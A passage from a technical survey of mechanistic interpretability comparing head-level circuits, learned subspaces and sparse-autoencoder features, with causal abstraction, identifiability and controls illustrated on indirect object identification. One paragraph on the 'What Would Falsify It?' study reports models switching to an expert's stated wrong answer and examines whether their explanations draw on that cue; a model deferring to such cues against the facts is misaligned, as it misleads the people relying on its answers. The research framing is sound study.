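A third head reverses the similarity between a country and its cities. In the residual stream, the vector for a country has an average cosine similarity of 0.17 with the vectors for its own cities. After the head's query and key weights transform them, the average is −0.47. As a result, when a sentence listed four cities in a country and one foreign city, the country's name attended most to the foreign city 98 per cent of the time. A description of a head in terms of SAE features therefore has to include the head's query and key weights, because the features'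 similarity in the residual stream can be misleading.

### One circle or seven features

Some models arrange the days of the week in a ring, which makes them a good example for converting a subspace into features. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* finds rings for both days and months in Mistral-7B, and moving an activation around a ring changes which day or month the model predicts.

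Put Monday at 0 degrees and each following day about 51 degrees further round. On the subspace view there is one unit, a plane, and its value is an angle. An SAE might instead learn seven features, one for each day, with all seven decoder directions in that plane. (Seven is only for illustration; a real SAE may learn more or fewer.)

Both descriptions identify the day, but they make different things easy to see. In the plane, moving to the next day is a single rotation of 51 degrees. With seven SAE features, it is a list of seven replacements, and the labels "Monday" and "Tuesday" don't show that the days are neighbours. Only the angles between the decoder directions show that. However, the SAE learns when each feature should be active, whereas the plane includes every angle and doesn't show which seven correspond to days.

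In practice the conversion is messier. In Mistral-7B, 77 SAE features responded to month names, and the 12 that contributed most accounted for only 28 per cent of their total activation. So the SAE did not simply learn one feature per month, and a researcher who wanted to recover the ring would first have to work out which features to group.

### Why the loss favours many features

A plane needs only two directions, and an SAE with those two could reconstruct every day exactly. The study shows why the usual training loss nevertheless rewards extra ones. Take the activation (3, 4), which has length 5, and let the loss be half the squared error plus the sum of the feature strengths. With features along the two axes, the best strengths are 2 and 3, because the penalty reduces each by 1. The loss is

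$$\tfrac{1}{2}(1^2 + 1^2) + (2 + 3) = 6$$

Now add a feature that points straight at the activation, along (0.6, 0.8). Using it alone, the best strength is 4, and the loss is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(1^2) + 4 = 4.5$$

The new feature doesn't expand what the SAE can represent, but it lowers the loss here, and the SAE can leave it inactive wherever it doesn't help. The study proves that adding any new direction within the subspace lowers the average loss if the activations are spread evenly over a circle or sphere, the penalty isn't too large, and the SAE always finds the best feature strengths. Training can therefore lower the loss by tiling a subspace with many features, each covering a small part of it.

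The proof covers SAEs that penalise the strength of their features, not TopK SAEs. The study's other argument, about SAEs that can activate fewer features than a concept has dimensions, applies to both. If the concept has $d$ dimensions and only $k$ features can be active, the number of features needed to reconstruct activations of length $t$ to within an error of $\varepsilon$ grows at least in proportion to

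$$\left(\frac{t}{\varepsilon}\right)^{(d-k)/k}$$

If a sparse autoencoder (SAE) represents a circle with only one feature active at a time, halving the error takes at least twice as many features. If two features can be active at once, two are enough to represent the circle, so a TopK SAE need not tile it.

A dictionary can also split a concept with no obvious circular structure across several features. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. Each feature that promoted "during" covered only some of the prompts, and the features became more specific as the dictionary grew. The researchers deal with this by grouping related features by hand.

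One remedy is to make each SAE unit a small subspace. The study that proves the result about the loss also trains such an SAE, whose units are groups of up to six dimensions. In Mistral-7B, a single group contained the full ring of months. In GPT-2 Small, the researchers tested whether the units that detect a family, such as weekdays, can also be used to identify which member is present. A classifier identified the member correctly 86.2 per cent of the time using one group, compared with 68.9 per cent using up to six features from the best ordinary SAE. The groups reconstructed activations slightly less well, and their labels predicted activity less accurately.

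### Stable subspaces under unstable features

Tiling could also help explain why SAEs trained from different seeds learn different features. If many arrangements of features around a circle work about equally well, each seed can produce a different arrangement in the same plane.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, looked for this pattern by training 96 TopK SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2, changing only the seed. For each feature in one SAE, they counted how many of the other 95 SAEs had a matching feature, defined as one with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. On average, a feature had a match in about 75 per cent of them. Many features recurred in nearly every run, while a smaller group recurred in almost none.

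The features in the second group were individually unstable, but together they occupied much the same region in each SAE. Gerasimov and colleagues found the main directions spanned by one SAE's unstable features and checked how well those directions described the unstable features of another. The borrowed directions did nearly as well as the other SAE's own. A classifier trained to recognise unstable features in one SAE also worked about equally well on others. In an artificial dataset with known low-dimensional concepts, SAEs recovered the right subspaces but not the individual directions.

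The result from the real model is much less specific than the circle example. The unstable features together spanned the equivalent of about 450 to 500 of the stream's 768 dimensions. A subspace that large contains around 60 per cent of a random vector's squared length, so some agreement between seeds is inevitable. The subspace also combines all the unstable features, so the agreement can't show that the plane for any one concept recurs. The artificial dataset gives more direct evidence that such planes recur, but the researchers had built the low-dimensional concepts into it.

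The unstable features were also active less often and tended to respond to fragments of words or punctuation. Removing them harmed the SAE's reconstructions and the model's predictions much less than removing stable features did, even when the researchers removed four times as many unstable ones. Hu and colleagues cite the study as an example of how an explanation can be stable at one level and unstable at another. When converting SAE features into a subspace, it is therefore useful to train several SAEs and check whether the subspace recurs, even if the features don't.

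### Why there is no dictionary of translations

Heads and subspaces have a many-to-many relationship. One head can write several variables in different parts of its output space, and several heads can write the same variable along one direction, as the S-Inhibition Heads do. The same is true of heads and SAE features, since a head can handle unrelated features and a feature can depend on several heads.

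An SAE feature can belong partly to several subspaces, even in the case of the days of the week, which looks simpler, with one subspace and seven features. A feature for "Monday morning", for example, might have one component in the plane for days and another in a subspace for the time of day. A researcher who assigned it entirely to the plane for days would lose the second component.

A conversion gives a table of partial matches, such as the share of a direction each head can write or the credit each head gets for a feature. It doesn't identify one SAE feature that corresponds to head 9.6, or one head that corresponds to a DAS direction. Keeping only the largest entry is a further choice, and the other entries may add up to most of the total.

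## Can one formal theory cover all three?

Researchers need a definition of a correct description that applies to any kind of unit, because partial matches between heads, directions and SAE features don't show whether two descriptions of a network are both correct. Causal abstraction, a theory of when a simple causal model correctly describes a more detailed one, provides such a definition. *Causal Abstraction* uses the theory to restate circuit analysis, DAS and SAEs in the same terms.

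The theory covers all three views but provides no basis for choosing between them. Each view uses a different kind of map from the network to an algorithm, and the result depends heavily on which maps researchers allow. If any map is allowed, a network fits every algorithm for its task. Even with strict limits, a very small network can fit tens of thousands of explanations.

### Intervening and translating

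A causal model consists of variables and rules, and each rule computes one variable from others. A neural network is a causal model whose variables are its activations and whose rules come from its weights. An algorithm is also a causal model, usually with far fewer variables. To intervene on a variable, a researcher replaces its rule with a fixed value and recomputes the variables that depend on it.

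Let $L$ be the network, or low-level model, and $H$ the algorithm, or high-level model. An alignment map $\tau$ turns a state of the network into a state of the algorithm. A related map $\omega$ turns interventions on the network into interventions on the algorithm. The algorithm describes the network exactly if, for every intervention $i$ that $\omega$ covers,

$$\tau\left(\text{Run}(L_i)\right) = \text{Run}\left(H_{\omega(i)}\right)$$

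On the left, the researcher intervenes on the network, runs it and translates the result. On the right, the researcher translates the intervention and then runs the algorithm with it. Both procedures must end in the same state.

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, give an example small enough to check by hand. A network does the earlier equality task with four inputs, each 0 or 1, and answers "yes" if both pairs are equal or both are unequal. Its first hidden layer has four units:

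$$h_1 = \text{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2), \quad h_2 = \text{ReLU}(x_2 - x_1), \quad h_3 = \text{ReLU}(x_3 - x_4), \quad h_4 = \text{ReLU}(x_4 - x_3)$$

The sum $p = h_1 + h_2$ is 0 if the first pair is equal and 1 if it is unequal, and $q = h_3 + h_4$ does the same for the second pair. Later layers compute $|p - q| - 0.99(p + q)$, and the network answers "yes" if the result is zero or less. If both pairs are unequal, the result is −1.98, so the answer is "yes". If only one pair is unequal, the result is 0.01, so the answer is "no".

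The proposed algorithm is the same as before, with one variable per pair for whether that pair is equal. The alignment map reads the first variable from $h_1$ and $h_2$, which are both 0 when the first pair is equal, and the second from $h_3$ and $h_4$.

For the inputs 1, 0, 1, 1, the answer is "no". Setting $h_1$ and $h_2$ to 0 makes both $p$ and $q$ 0, so the network answers "yes". In the algorithm, the same intervention changes the first variable from "unequal" to "equal", and the answer also becomes "yes". The algorithm has to match the network under every intervention of this kind, as well as on ordinary inputs.

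The map in this example ignores the second hidden layer, merges $h_1$ and $h_2$ into one variable, and treats the values (1, 0) and (0, 1) as the same value, "unequal". *Causal Abstraction* shows that these three operations are enough to build any map that assigns groups of a network's variables to the variables of an algorithm.

### Each view as a kind of map

The object view keeps the network's variables as they are and groups them. For example, the 64 numbers that a head computes before its output matrix form one group. The subspace view changes the variables before grouping them. DAS rotates an activation and then groups the new coordinates, which is why it could describe the "and" network whose hidden units each mixed two inputs. The rotation loses no information because it can be reversed.

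Rotations complicate the idea of an intervention. Suppose a researcher sets the component of a two-unit activation along $(1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$ to zero. The activation (3, 1) becomes (1, −1), and (5, 1) becomes (2, −2). Neither unit gets a fixed value, so this is not an ordinary intervention on either. The theory therefore allows interventions whose effect on a variable depends on the rule that originally set its value. As with ordinary interventions, those on different variables must give the same result in either order, and a second intervention on the same variable must override the first. Interventions on directions at right angles meet both conditions.

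In the feature view, the SAE's encoder converts activations into features, and its decoder is supposed to convert them back. The reconstruction is never perfect in practice, so *Causal Abstraction* treats SAEs as approximate translations.

Overlapping features can also be hard to change independently. In the earlier example of three features in two dimensions, the activation (2, 0) gives the strengths 2, 0 and 0. If a researcher tries to raise the second feature to 1 by adding its direction, the activation becomes (1.5, 0.87), for which the encoder gives strengths of 1.5, 0 and 0. The second feature stays at 0, while the first falls. This limits how far SAE features can be treated as independent variables, although editing a feature can still have a useful effect on the output.

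| View | Change of variables | What represents a high-level variable | Reversible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object | None | A group of existing activations, such as a head's output | Yes |
| Subspace | A learned rotation | A few of the new coordinates | Yes |
| Feature | An SAE's encoder | One or more feature strengths | Only approximately |

### A circuit as a model with three variables

A circuit claim becomes a causal model with an input $X$, an output $Y$ and a switch $Z$. The switch is 0 when the network runs normally and 1 when the researcher has ablated everything outside the circuit. The rule for the output is

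$$Y = \begin{cases} \text{the full network's output} & \text{if } Z = 0 \\ \text{the behaviour on } X & \text{if } Z = 1 \text{ and } X \text{ belongs to the task} \end{cases}$$

When the switch is on, the model does not cover inputs outside the task. For IOI, $X$ is a sentence, and setting $Z$ to 1 means replacing the output of every head outside the 26-head circuit with that head's average output. The network satisfies the theory's condition if the circuit still does the task.

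This model is much simpler than Wang and colleagues' account of their circuit. It has no variable for the repeated name or its position, and it doesn't describe what any head does. To express and test those claims, a researcher needs a larger algorithm with a variable for the position, and interchange interventions to test it with. The patches that reversed the position signal in the S-Inhibition Heads are evidence of this kind. The whole circuit's score of 87 per cent supports only the three-variable model.

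That score also shows that real matches are rarely exact. To measure an approximate match, a researcher chooses a way to compare the two states, a distribution of interventions to test and a way to summarise the comparisons. Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) checks whether the outputs agree and averages the results, while other scores compare probabilities or logits. The theory makes these choices explicit but doesn't determine which ones are right for a given purpose.

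It also defines precisely what it means for two descriptions at different levels of detail to fit together. If one algorithm exactly describes a network, and a simpler algorithm exactly describes the first, then the simpler one also exactly describes the network. A claim about a whole head could fit with a claim about directions inside it in this way. The guarantee is weaker when the matches are approximate. Two steps that each fail on 10 per cent of interventions could together fail on 20 per cent, if the failures occur in different cases.

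### Any algorithm fits if any map is allowed

*Causal Abstraction* allows nonlinear maps because requiring linearity might rule out real structure. Some small recurrent networks, for example, appear to store sequences in ways that no rotation can separate.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that this freedom has a high price. If the map can be any reversible function, then every algorithm for a task matches every network that solves the task, given some fairly weak assumptions:

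- The possible inputs are countable, as texts are.
- Different inputs produce different activations at every layer.
- At every layer, some activation leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough layers and neurons to fit the algorithm's steps in order.
- The network solves the task, so it agrees with the algorithm on ordinary inputs.

Sutter and colleagues show that the second assumption almost certainly holds for a transformer with random weights, if one ignores rounding. The third can fail in theory, though in practice language models seem able to produce every output.

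The assumptions allow the map itself to perform the algorithm's computation. Each input produces a different activation, so a flexible enough map can assign to each activation the value that the algorithm gives the variable for that input. An interchange intervention then combines a value from one input with the remaining information from another, and the map has to convert this combination back into an activation. If the combination never occurs naturally, the map can convert it into any activation that makes the network output the algorithm's answer, and the third assumption guarantees that such an activation exists.

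A proof that such a map exists doesn't mean training will find it, so Sutter and colleagues also ran experiments. They replaced the rotation in DAS with a reversible neural network and tested an algorithm for IOI that records only the order in which the names appear. They used Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. The IIA was perfect even for models with random weights, which can't do the task. After training, the two smallest models still can't do the task, but their IIA was lower.

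Flexible maps still failed in some cases. On the equality task, Sutter and colleagues tried an algorithm that first stores the identity of the first object. Its IIA stayed at about 50 per cent with every map, probably because the reversible network was too small. When they tested the IOI map on names not used in training, the IIA was low, so their perfect scores depended on using the same names for training and testing. Testing a flexible map on new names and other changed inputs is therefore a valuable check.

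The usual reply is that researchers must restrict the map. Sutter and colleagues recommend linear maps if there is reason to believe that the model represents the relevant variables linearly. Their results partly support this. In the 410-million-parameter model, an eight-layer nonlinear map gave a nearly perfect IIA throughout training, while the IIA of a linear map rose roughly as the model got better at the task. But the linear map's IIA sometimes exceeded the model's accuracy, so even a linear map may partly learn the task itself. The illusion that Makelov and colleagues found also involved a linear direction.

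The restriction is also somewhat circular. Researchers want to use causal abstraction to find out whether a variable is linear, but they have to assume an answer before they start. If they allow only linear maps, they may miss a variable that the model stores in another form, and if they allow more, a high score is weaker evidence. Sutter and colleagues call this the non-linear representation dilemma and compare it to an older, unresolved debate about how complex a probe should be.

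Philosophers have discussed a similar problem for decades. If any mapping from physical states to computational states counts, almost any object can be said to perform almost any computation. One well-known response, from David Chalmers, requires the parts of the object to have the same causal relations as the parts of the computation. The new theorem suggests that this isn't enough when a researcher can use any map to define the parts. Geiger and colleagues argue that the question of which maps to allow is best studied in connection with generalisation and prediction, and the failure on new names illustrates why.

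### Colours, shapes and kinds of object

Restricting the map doesn't always leave a single description. For example, a network might sort pictures into red eggs, red cubes, blue eggs and blue cubes. One of its layers has two dimensions, with colour along the first (red is 1, blue is −1) and shape along the second (egg is 1, cube is −1). A red egg is at (1, 1) and a blue cube is at (−1, −1).

The natural description on the subspace view has two variables, colour and shape. A second description has four units, one for each kind of object, whose directions point from the centre to the four corners. A third lists every picture and its activation. All three correctly give the network's output for the listed pictures.

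The first two descriptions also agree about interventions. In the first, changing a red egg's colour to blue moves the activation from (1, 1) to (−1, 1). In the second, the same change switches off "red egg" and switches on "blue egg". So the descriptions don't conflict, and a researcher can translate one into the other.

An SAE would tend to learn one feature for each of the four kinds of object for the same reason that it tends to tile a plane with many features. A single feature for "red egg" needs a strength of about 1.41, while separate features for "red" and "egg" need a total strength of 2. The loss is therefore lower with the single feature, even if later layers use colour and shape separately.

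The descriptions differ more if the researcher has never seen one of the combinations, such as a blue cube. The description with colour and shape would still predict the blue cube's activation, while the one with kinds of object would have no unit for it. If the prediction is right, that is a good reason to prefer colour and shape. Someone who only wants to check that the network treats all red eggs alike may find the four kinds more convenient.

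### Counting the explanations of one small network

*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) looked for explanations that really conflict, so the ones it found are harder to reconcile. The researchers trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute "exclusive or" (XOR), which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. Several formulas compute XOR. One checks that at least one input is true and that they aren't both true. Another checks whether only the first is true or only the second is. The network was small enough to search exhaustively for circuits.

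They first looked for circuits and then interpreted them, as researchers usually do on the object view. They found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly when run alone. On average, each circuit had about 536 consistent interpretations, each assigning a logical operation to every neuron. This gave 45,543 explanations in total.

They then worked in the other direction, starting with two algorithms and looking for neurons that could hold their intermediate steps. Both algorithms fitted the network with an IIA of 100 per cent, and there were 159 ways to assign their steps to neurons. A perfect score therefore wasn't enough to determine which algorithm the network used or which neurons held its steps.

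When the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 for the first strategy and from 8 to 3,700 for the second. Fewer than 2 per cent of the networks had exactly one assignment of an algorithm to neurons, and none had exactly one interpreted circuit. Training a network on several logical operations at once reduced the number of explanations, but only up to about four operations.

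These counts probably exaggerate the problem for language models. XOR has only four possible inputs, apart from a little noise added in training, so there are few inputs on which a wrong explanation could fail. The researchers also accepted any circuit that gave the right outputs by itself, without checking further for completeness as Wang and colleagues did with the IOI circuit. But size alone doesn't seem to solve the problem, since Méloux and colleagues found 3,209 working circuits in the last few layers of a larger network trained to tell handwritten zeros from ones.

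If two explanations both let someone predict and control the network, it may not matter which one they use. Someone who wants to know which steps the network actually takes needs stricter tests, such as ones that also show why the parts left out of an explanation don't matter. Méloux and colleagues doubt that simplicity alone can decide between the explanations. It did not single one out in their experiments, and they question whether one extra node is reason enough to reject an entirely different explanation.

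### Choosing by description length

*From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues, 2026) gives simplicity a larger role. It separates a model's parts and their connections from the functions those parts compute. A researcher can explain a part by its place in the structure or by its function, and the two explanations must agree. This rules out giving two parts different labels if they compute the same function.

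An explanation must also be faithful, which here means that someone could use it to reconstruct the function of each part to within a chosen tolerance. Among faithful explanations, Gauderis and colleagues prefer the one with the shortest description. They divide the length of a description into two costs:

$$L = L^{\text{rep}} + L^{\text{int}}$$

The representation cost $L^{\text{rep}}$ is the number of bits needed to write down the wiring and the function of each part. The interpretation cost $L^{\text{int}}$ is the further cost of relating those functions to ideas a person understands. Splitting a complicated part into simpler ones can lower $L^{\text{rep}}$, but splitting too far means the wiring takes more bits to write down.

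This way of counting can favour a different description from the one an SAE's loss favours. Suppose the picture network had to recognise ten colours and ten shapes. Describing it by colour and shape separately takes 20 units, while describing it by each combination of colour and shape takes 100. An SAE's usual loss doesn't penalise the size of the dictionary, so it can favour the 100-unit description. A description length counts every part, so it favours the 20-unit one unless those units are much harder to describe or understand.

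The paper's parsimony theorem concerns rewriting a model $M$ as a model $M'$ that computes the same function and has a representation cost that is no higher. The new description is at least as short overall if and only if

$$L^{\text{rep}}(M) - L^{\text{rep}}(M') \ge L^{\text{int}}(M') - L^{\text{int}}(M)$$

The rewriting must save at least as many bits in describing the parts as it adds in interpreting them. Suppose describing the original parts takes 100 bits and interpreting them takes 40, while the new parts take 70 and 60. The total falls from 140 to 130, so the rewriting is worthwhile. If interpreting the new parts took 80 bits instead, the total would rise to 150.

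The theorem follows almost directly from the definition of the total, so it is mainly a way to keep track of the total's two parts. It makes clear that compressing a model is not enough to explain it. But it doesn't supply the interpretation cost, which depends on the reader. It also doesn't show that the shortest description is unique or that it matches the steps the network takes. The total is only an upper limit on the length of the best explanation, so lowering it doesn't prove that the best explanation has become shorter.

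Gauderis and colleagues show that compression always helps if the researcher's measure of representation cost ranks descriptions by how easy they are to understand. This is true, but finding such a measure is the difficult part. They suggest building in a preference for properties such as sparsity, because they think the patterns a capable model relies on are often ones people can understand. Whether that holds for a particular model has to be tested.

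In principle, description length could also help with the problem of unrestricted maps, because a map that memorises inputs would take many bits to write down. But the framework is not yet a practical tool, and making it one requires measures of faithfulness and complexity that researchers can calculate efficiently. Gauderis and colleagues see their method as a source of candidate parts and algorithms, which researchers could then test with DAS.

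## What must be tested before a claim is promoted from one view to another?

Causal abstraction tests a finished description of a network, but researchers more often have a finding in one view and want to restate it in another. For example, someone who knows that the S-Inhibition Heads affect the answer in indirect object identification (IOI) may want to say that certain SAE features encode the position of the repeated name. Here, "promotion" means restating a finding this way after running the tests the new claim requires. There seems to be no standard procedure under this name, so the one below combines published standards for causal claims and applies them to IOI.

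Restating a claim in terms of a different unit adds something that the original evidence did not cover. Patching a head doesn't show which part of its output matters, and finding that part doesn't show that an SAE has learned it. In IOI, published experiments largely support the step from heads to a subspace, but only partly support the step from the subspace to SAE features.

### How much does the new claim assert?

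Shi and colleagues distinguish six levels of claim about a feature. The examples in the last column apply these levels to the position of the repeated name.

| Level | What the claim asserts | Example from IOI |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Representation | Some decoder predicts the feature better by using the activation than without it | A classifier guesses better than chance whether the repeated name came first |
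| 2. Accessibility | A decoder of a stated type recovers the value to within a stated error | A linear readout is nearly always right |
| 3. Identification | The method has found the feature's own direction, apart from its sign and scale | The learned direction is the one along which the model stores the position |
| 4. Functional substitution | Replacing the activation with its reconstruction preserves the model's behaviour | The model still answers "Mary" when it runs on an SAE's reconstruction |
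| 5. Causal deployment | Intervening on the feature changes behaviour through the claimed pathway | Reversing the position makes the Name Movers attend to "John" |
| 6. Mechanistic faithfulness | The account predicts behaviour and internal changes that nobody used to build it | It predicts where the Name Movers attend in new kinds of sentence |

A claim can pass at one level and fail at an earlier one, so each level needs its own evidence. The result can also depend on the type of decoder, so a poor result from a linear probe doesn't show that a feature is absent. Suppose a layer has one dimension and stores two features as $h = f_1 - f_2$, where each feature is independently 1 in 1 per cent of inputs and 0 otherwise. A decoder that reads positive values as the first feature and negative values as the second fails only when both are present. It explains about 99 per cent of the variance in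 each feature, whereas the best linear decoder explains only half.

Level 5 requires the effect to come through the claimed pathway. Makelov and colleagues found a misleading direction in an MLP block that changed the output through a route the model doesn't normally use, so it would fail this level.

Joshi and colleagues match each claim to the rung of Pearl's ladder that it requires. One of their examples is a patch to head 9.6 during IOI. If the answer changes, the patch shows that intervening on this head changes the answer on the tested prompts. It doesn't show that head 9.6 is *the* mechanism for IOI, because other heads might have the same effect. It also doesn't show that the model would have failed on one particular sentence without the head, since that counterfactual claim requires a model of what stays fixed when the head changes. DAS also provides evidence about interventions,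 because interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is an average over many pairs of inputs.

Researchers often describe their results in stronger terms than this. In a pilot study, Joshi and colleagues used the language model Claude Opus 4.5, with human oversight, to compare the wording of claims in 50 interpretability papers with the methods behind them. Of 185 claims, 53.5 per cent could be read as stronger than the method supports. The figure was 47.0 per cent when the researchers stopped counting conventional phrases such as "the circuit", and 41.9 per cent when the same model repeated the task automatically. The wording of these claims could easily mislead a reader, but the figures don't imply that the findings are wrong.

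Evidence of the right kind can still fit several hypotheses equally well. Joshi and colleagues call such a set of hypotheses an equivalence class. For example, patching a plane has the same effect whichever pair of axes describes it, so the patch gives no reason to label one axis "position" and the other "name". Promoting a claim about a subspace to a claim about individual features requires evidence that distinguishes the axes.

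### Each method has its own assumptions

Lin and Liu (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, argue that a good score doesn't show that an explanation is the right one. That conclusion depends on further assumptions, which differ between methods:

| View | Typical evidence | Assumptions that remain untested |
|---|---|---|
| Object | Patching heads changes the logit difference | The patch does not activate a dormant route, and the circuit includes every route the model uses |
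| Subspace | DAS reaches a high IIA | The optimisation found a real correspondence and not a spurious one |
| Feature | Steering a feature changes the output | The dictionary matches the model's own features, and these do not split into simpler ones |

Promoting a claim to another view replaces the assumptions it depends on. Even perfect evidence that the S-Inhibition Heads are part of the circuit would not show whether an SAE's dictionary matches the model's features.

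Lin and Liu propose that papers state whether they make a causal claim and name the strategy that supports it. They would also have papers list their assumptions, test at least one or say what would count against it, and explain how the conclusions would change if an assumption failed. None of the ten papers they audited had a section on such assumptions. Six discussed them partially and four not at all. Five papers treated a score as sufficient causal support, and three more did so in part.

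Lin and Liu then had two people assess 30 papers, and again found no section on assumptions. But the two assessors saw only titles, abstracts and publication details, so they could not have found a section in the main text. Based on the same material, between 19 and 26 of the papers used a score in place of an argument about assumptions, depending on how Lin and Liu resolved disagreements. One author separately checked 20 of these abstracts and counted 16 that did so. The ten-paper audit is better evidence that researchers rarely state their assumptions, though Lin and Liu chose the papers deliberately and only one person assessed them.

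Their criticism of the IOI paper is also too strong. They say that Wang and colleagues patched ten heads and did not claim to have found every causal pathway. But the circuit has 26 heads, and although Wang and colleagues did not call completeness an assumption, they tested for it and reported that the circuit failed the hardest version of the test.

### The choice of unit is also a hypothesis

Hu and colleagues warn that researchers tend to assume a behaviour is organised at the level where their method gave promising results. They recommend stating precisely what behaviour needs explaining, treating the chosen unit as a hypothesis, and checking it against larger and smaller units.

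Their examples from neuroscience and machine learning show that either level can be the right one. In the prefrontal cortex, researchers could still decode task information from a population of neurons after excluding the individually selective ones. A study of only the selective neurons would have missed this information. But other researchers have found single units in artificial networks that respond to recognisable concepts and change the network's behaviour when manipulated.

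Before promoting a claim, researchers should compare the new unit with the old one on the same inputs. If intervening on a subspace switches the model's answer no more reliably than intervening on the whole head, the subspace must have some other advantage, such as leaving other variables unchanged. Similarly, restating a finding in terms of SAE features doesn't show that those features explain the behaviour better than the subspace does.

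Comparing levels also helps separate the effect of intervening on a unit from the unit's role. Hu and colleagues describe zebra finch experiments in which temporarily silencing one brain region disrupted singing at once, but permanently damaging the same region caused only a temporary deficit. The sudden silencing had removed the region's own contribution and also disturbed later circuits. Patching a head can have similar side effects, so promoting a claim requires predicting which later quantities should change and which should not.

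### Controls that remove only the variable

A random direction is a common control, but almost any learned direction can look specific when compared with one. For example, *What Would Falsify It?* (Eftekharizadeh, 2026) gave language models multiple-choice questions along with a sentence saying that an expert had chosen a particular wrong option. In three models, this sentence raised the rate of that wrong answer by 64 to 68 percentage points. The models then explained their answers, and the study tested whether they used information about the expert's choice while writing the explanations.

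In one model, a learned direction predicted the expert's choice very accurately, with an $R^2$ of 0.95. Intervening on it had a larger effect than intervening on a random direction with matched geometry. But Eftekharizadeh also learned a direction by the same procedure after scrambling the labels for the expert's choice, and it produced 61 to 76 per cent of the effect. Most of the effect therefore did not depend on which option the expert had chosen. The relevant quantity is the difference

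$$\text{specific effect} = \Delta(I_C) - \Delta(I_0)$$

where $\Delta(I_C)$ is the effect of intervening on the variable, and $\Delta(I_0)$ is the effect of a control that resembles it as closely as possible but contains no information about the variable.

Suppose patching a position subspace switches 75 per cent of IOI answers. If patching a random subspace switches 5 per cent, the specific effect appears to be 70 percentage points. But if patching a subspace trained on shuffled position labels switches 55 per cent, the specific effect is only 20 points.

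The two interventions should also change the activation by similar amounts. In a fourth model, one of Eftekharizadeh's tests passed its control, but the edits differed in size, which weakens the result. A failed control shows only that the experiment did not establish the claim. The model could still use the variable through another subspace or a nonlinear representation, and the original finding is unaffected.

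Researchers should choose the patching site and the threshold for success before they see the results. Otherwise they could try every layer and report the one where the patch happened to work. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) also argues that a fixed threshold stops researchers from quietly weakening a claim after it fails. In *A Statistical Framework for Mechanistic Claims in Neural Networks*, Bugaud tested 15 hypotheses about simple recurrent networks against thresholds set in advance and rejected 13 of them.

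### From S-Inhibition Heads to a subspace

The claim that the four S-Inhibition Heads matter is fairly narrow, because it covers only their effect on the Name Movers in IOI sentences. The heads may also do other things. Mechanistic Validity's *Case Study*, part of an online framework for assessing interpretability claims, notes that Wang and colleagues did not check whether ablating their circuit harms related tasks such as subject-verb agreement.

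The promoted claim is that the heads write a particular subspace of the residual stream, and that replacing its contents changes the repeated name's position without changing which name it is. Four tests would support it:

| Test | Control | Result that would block the promotion | Published IOI evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch the subspace from a sentence with the other position, using new names and templates | A subspace trained on shuffled position labels, with edits of similar size | The control works about as well | DAS reached an IIA of about 70 per cent on a new template; there is no comparison with shuffled labels |
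| Patch from a sentence with a different repeated name in the same position | A patch that changes the position as well | The change of name alone has a large effect | Changing only the name had little effect in the heads that supply the signal, but this is not a test of the subspace |
| Patch the subspace while holding the Name Movers' queries at their original values | Hold the queries of other heads in the same layers instead | Most of the effect remains, so it uses another route | Most of the effect remained when researchers patched only the part that these queries read |
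| Patch only what the four heads contribute along the subspace | The same patch for other heads in layers 7 and 8 | The other heads have a similar effect | Only the S-Inhibition Heads' contributions differed between the two name orders |

The evidence in the last two rows, from Makelov and colleagues' study of the patching illusion, is strong because it links the direction to both the heads that write it and those that read it.

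But "position" could still mean either the distance between the two occurrences of the repeated name or whether that name first appeared before or after "and". Makelov and colleagues patched between sentences that differed only in the order of the two names, which changes both.

Adding words to the sentence can separate them. Consider three versions, counting each word and comma as one token:

- **A:** "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". John comes second, and the two occurrences are six tokens apart.
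- **B:** "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to". John comes first, and the distance is eight.
- **C:** "When Mary and John went to the big old store, John gave a drink to". John comes second, and the distance is eight.

The two hypotheses predict different answers after a successful patch:

| Patch | If the subspace carries the order | If the subspace carries the distance |
|---|---|---|
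| From B into A | "John" | "John" |
| From C into A | "Mary" | "John" |
| From B into C | "John" | "Mary" |

In the second row, the distance hypothesis predicts "John" because "Mary" is eight tokens before the second "John" in sentence A, so the Name Movers would avoid "Mary". These are predictions, not measured results. The first row is the usual experiment, which can't distinguish the hypotheses. Testing the other two rows would also move the claim towards Shi and colleagues' sixth level, because nobody used those sentences to find the subspace.

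There is therefore good evidence for the first promotion if the claim is that the S-Inhibition Heads write a subspace carrying *some* signal about the repeated name's position. Published patches of the subspace don't yet show exactly what that signal is. A control with shuffled labels would also help, because DAS selects a direction based on its effect on the answer.

### From the subspace to SAE features

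This second step is not always necessary. Joshi and colleagues suggest that steering may require only the right subspace, while editing knowledge requires its individual elements. Researchers who want to change the position signal in IOI could stop at the subspace, but they might prefer SAE features for finding that signal in ordinary text, because they can search the features' activity without first choosing a variable.

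The promoted claim should usually be about a group of features, because an SAE can split one variable across many features, as one did with the order of the names in head 10.0's queries.

A small hypothetical example shows how a group can succeed where its members fail. Suppose the position subspace is the horizontal axis, and changing the position means moving the activation by (4, 0). Two SAE features have the decoder directions (0.8, 0.6) and (0.8, −0.6). Raising the strength of each by 2.5 gives

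$$2.5\,(0.8,\, 0.6) + 2.5\,(0.8,\, -0.6) = (4,\, 0)$$

Together the features reproduce the patch exactly. Raising only the first gives (2, 1.5), which is half the required movement plus an unwanted vertical change. Each feature's direction has a cosine similarity of 0.8 with the subspace, but neither reproduces the patch on its own. Mechanistic Validity classifies a claim based on such a similarity as no more than "Proposed", a status that requires no causal evidence.

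| Test | Control | Result that would block the promotion |
|---|---|---|
| Use the features' strengths to predict the position in new sentences, with names and distances varied separately | Neighbouring features, and other labels such as the name itself | The label fits other features as well, or another label fits these features better |
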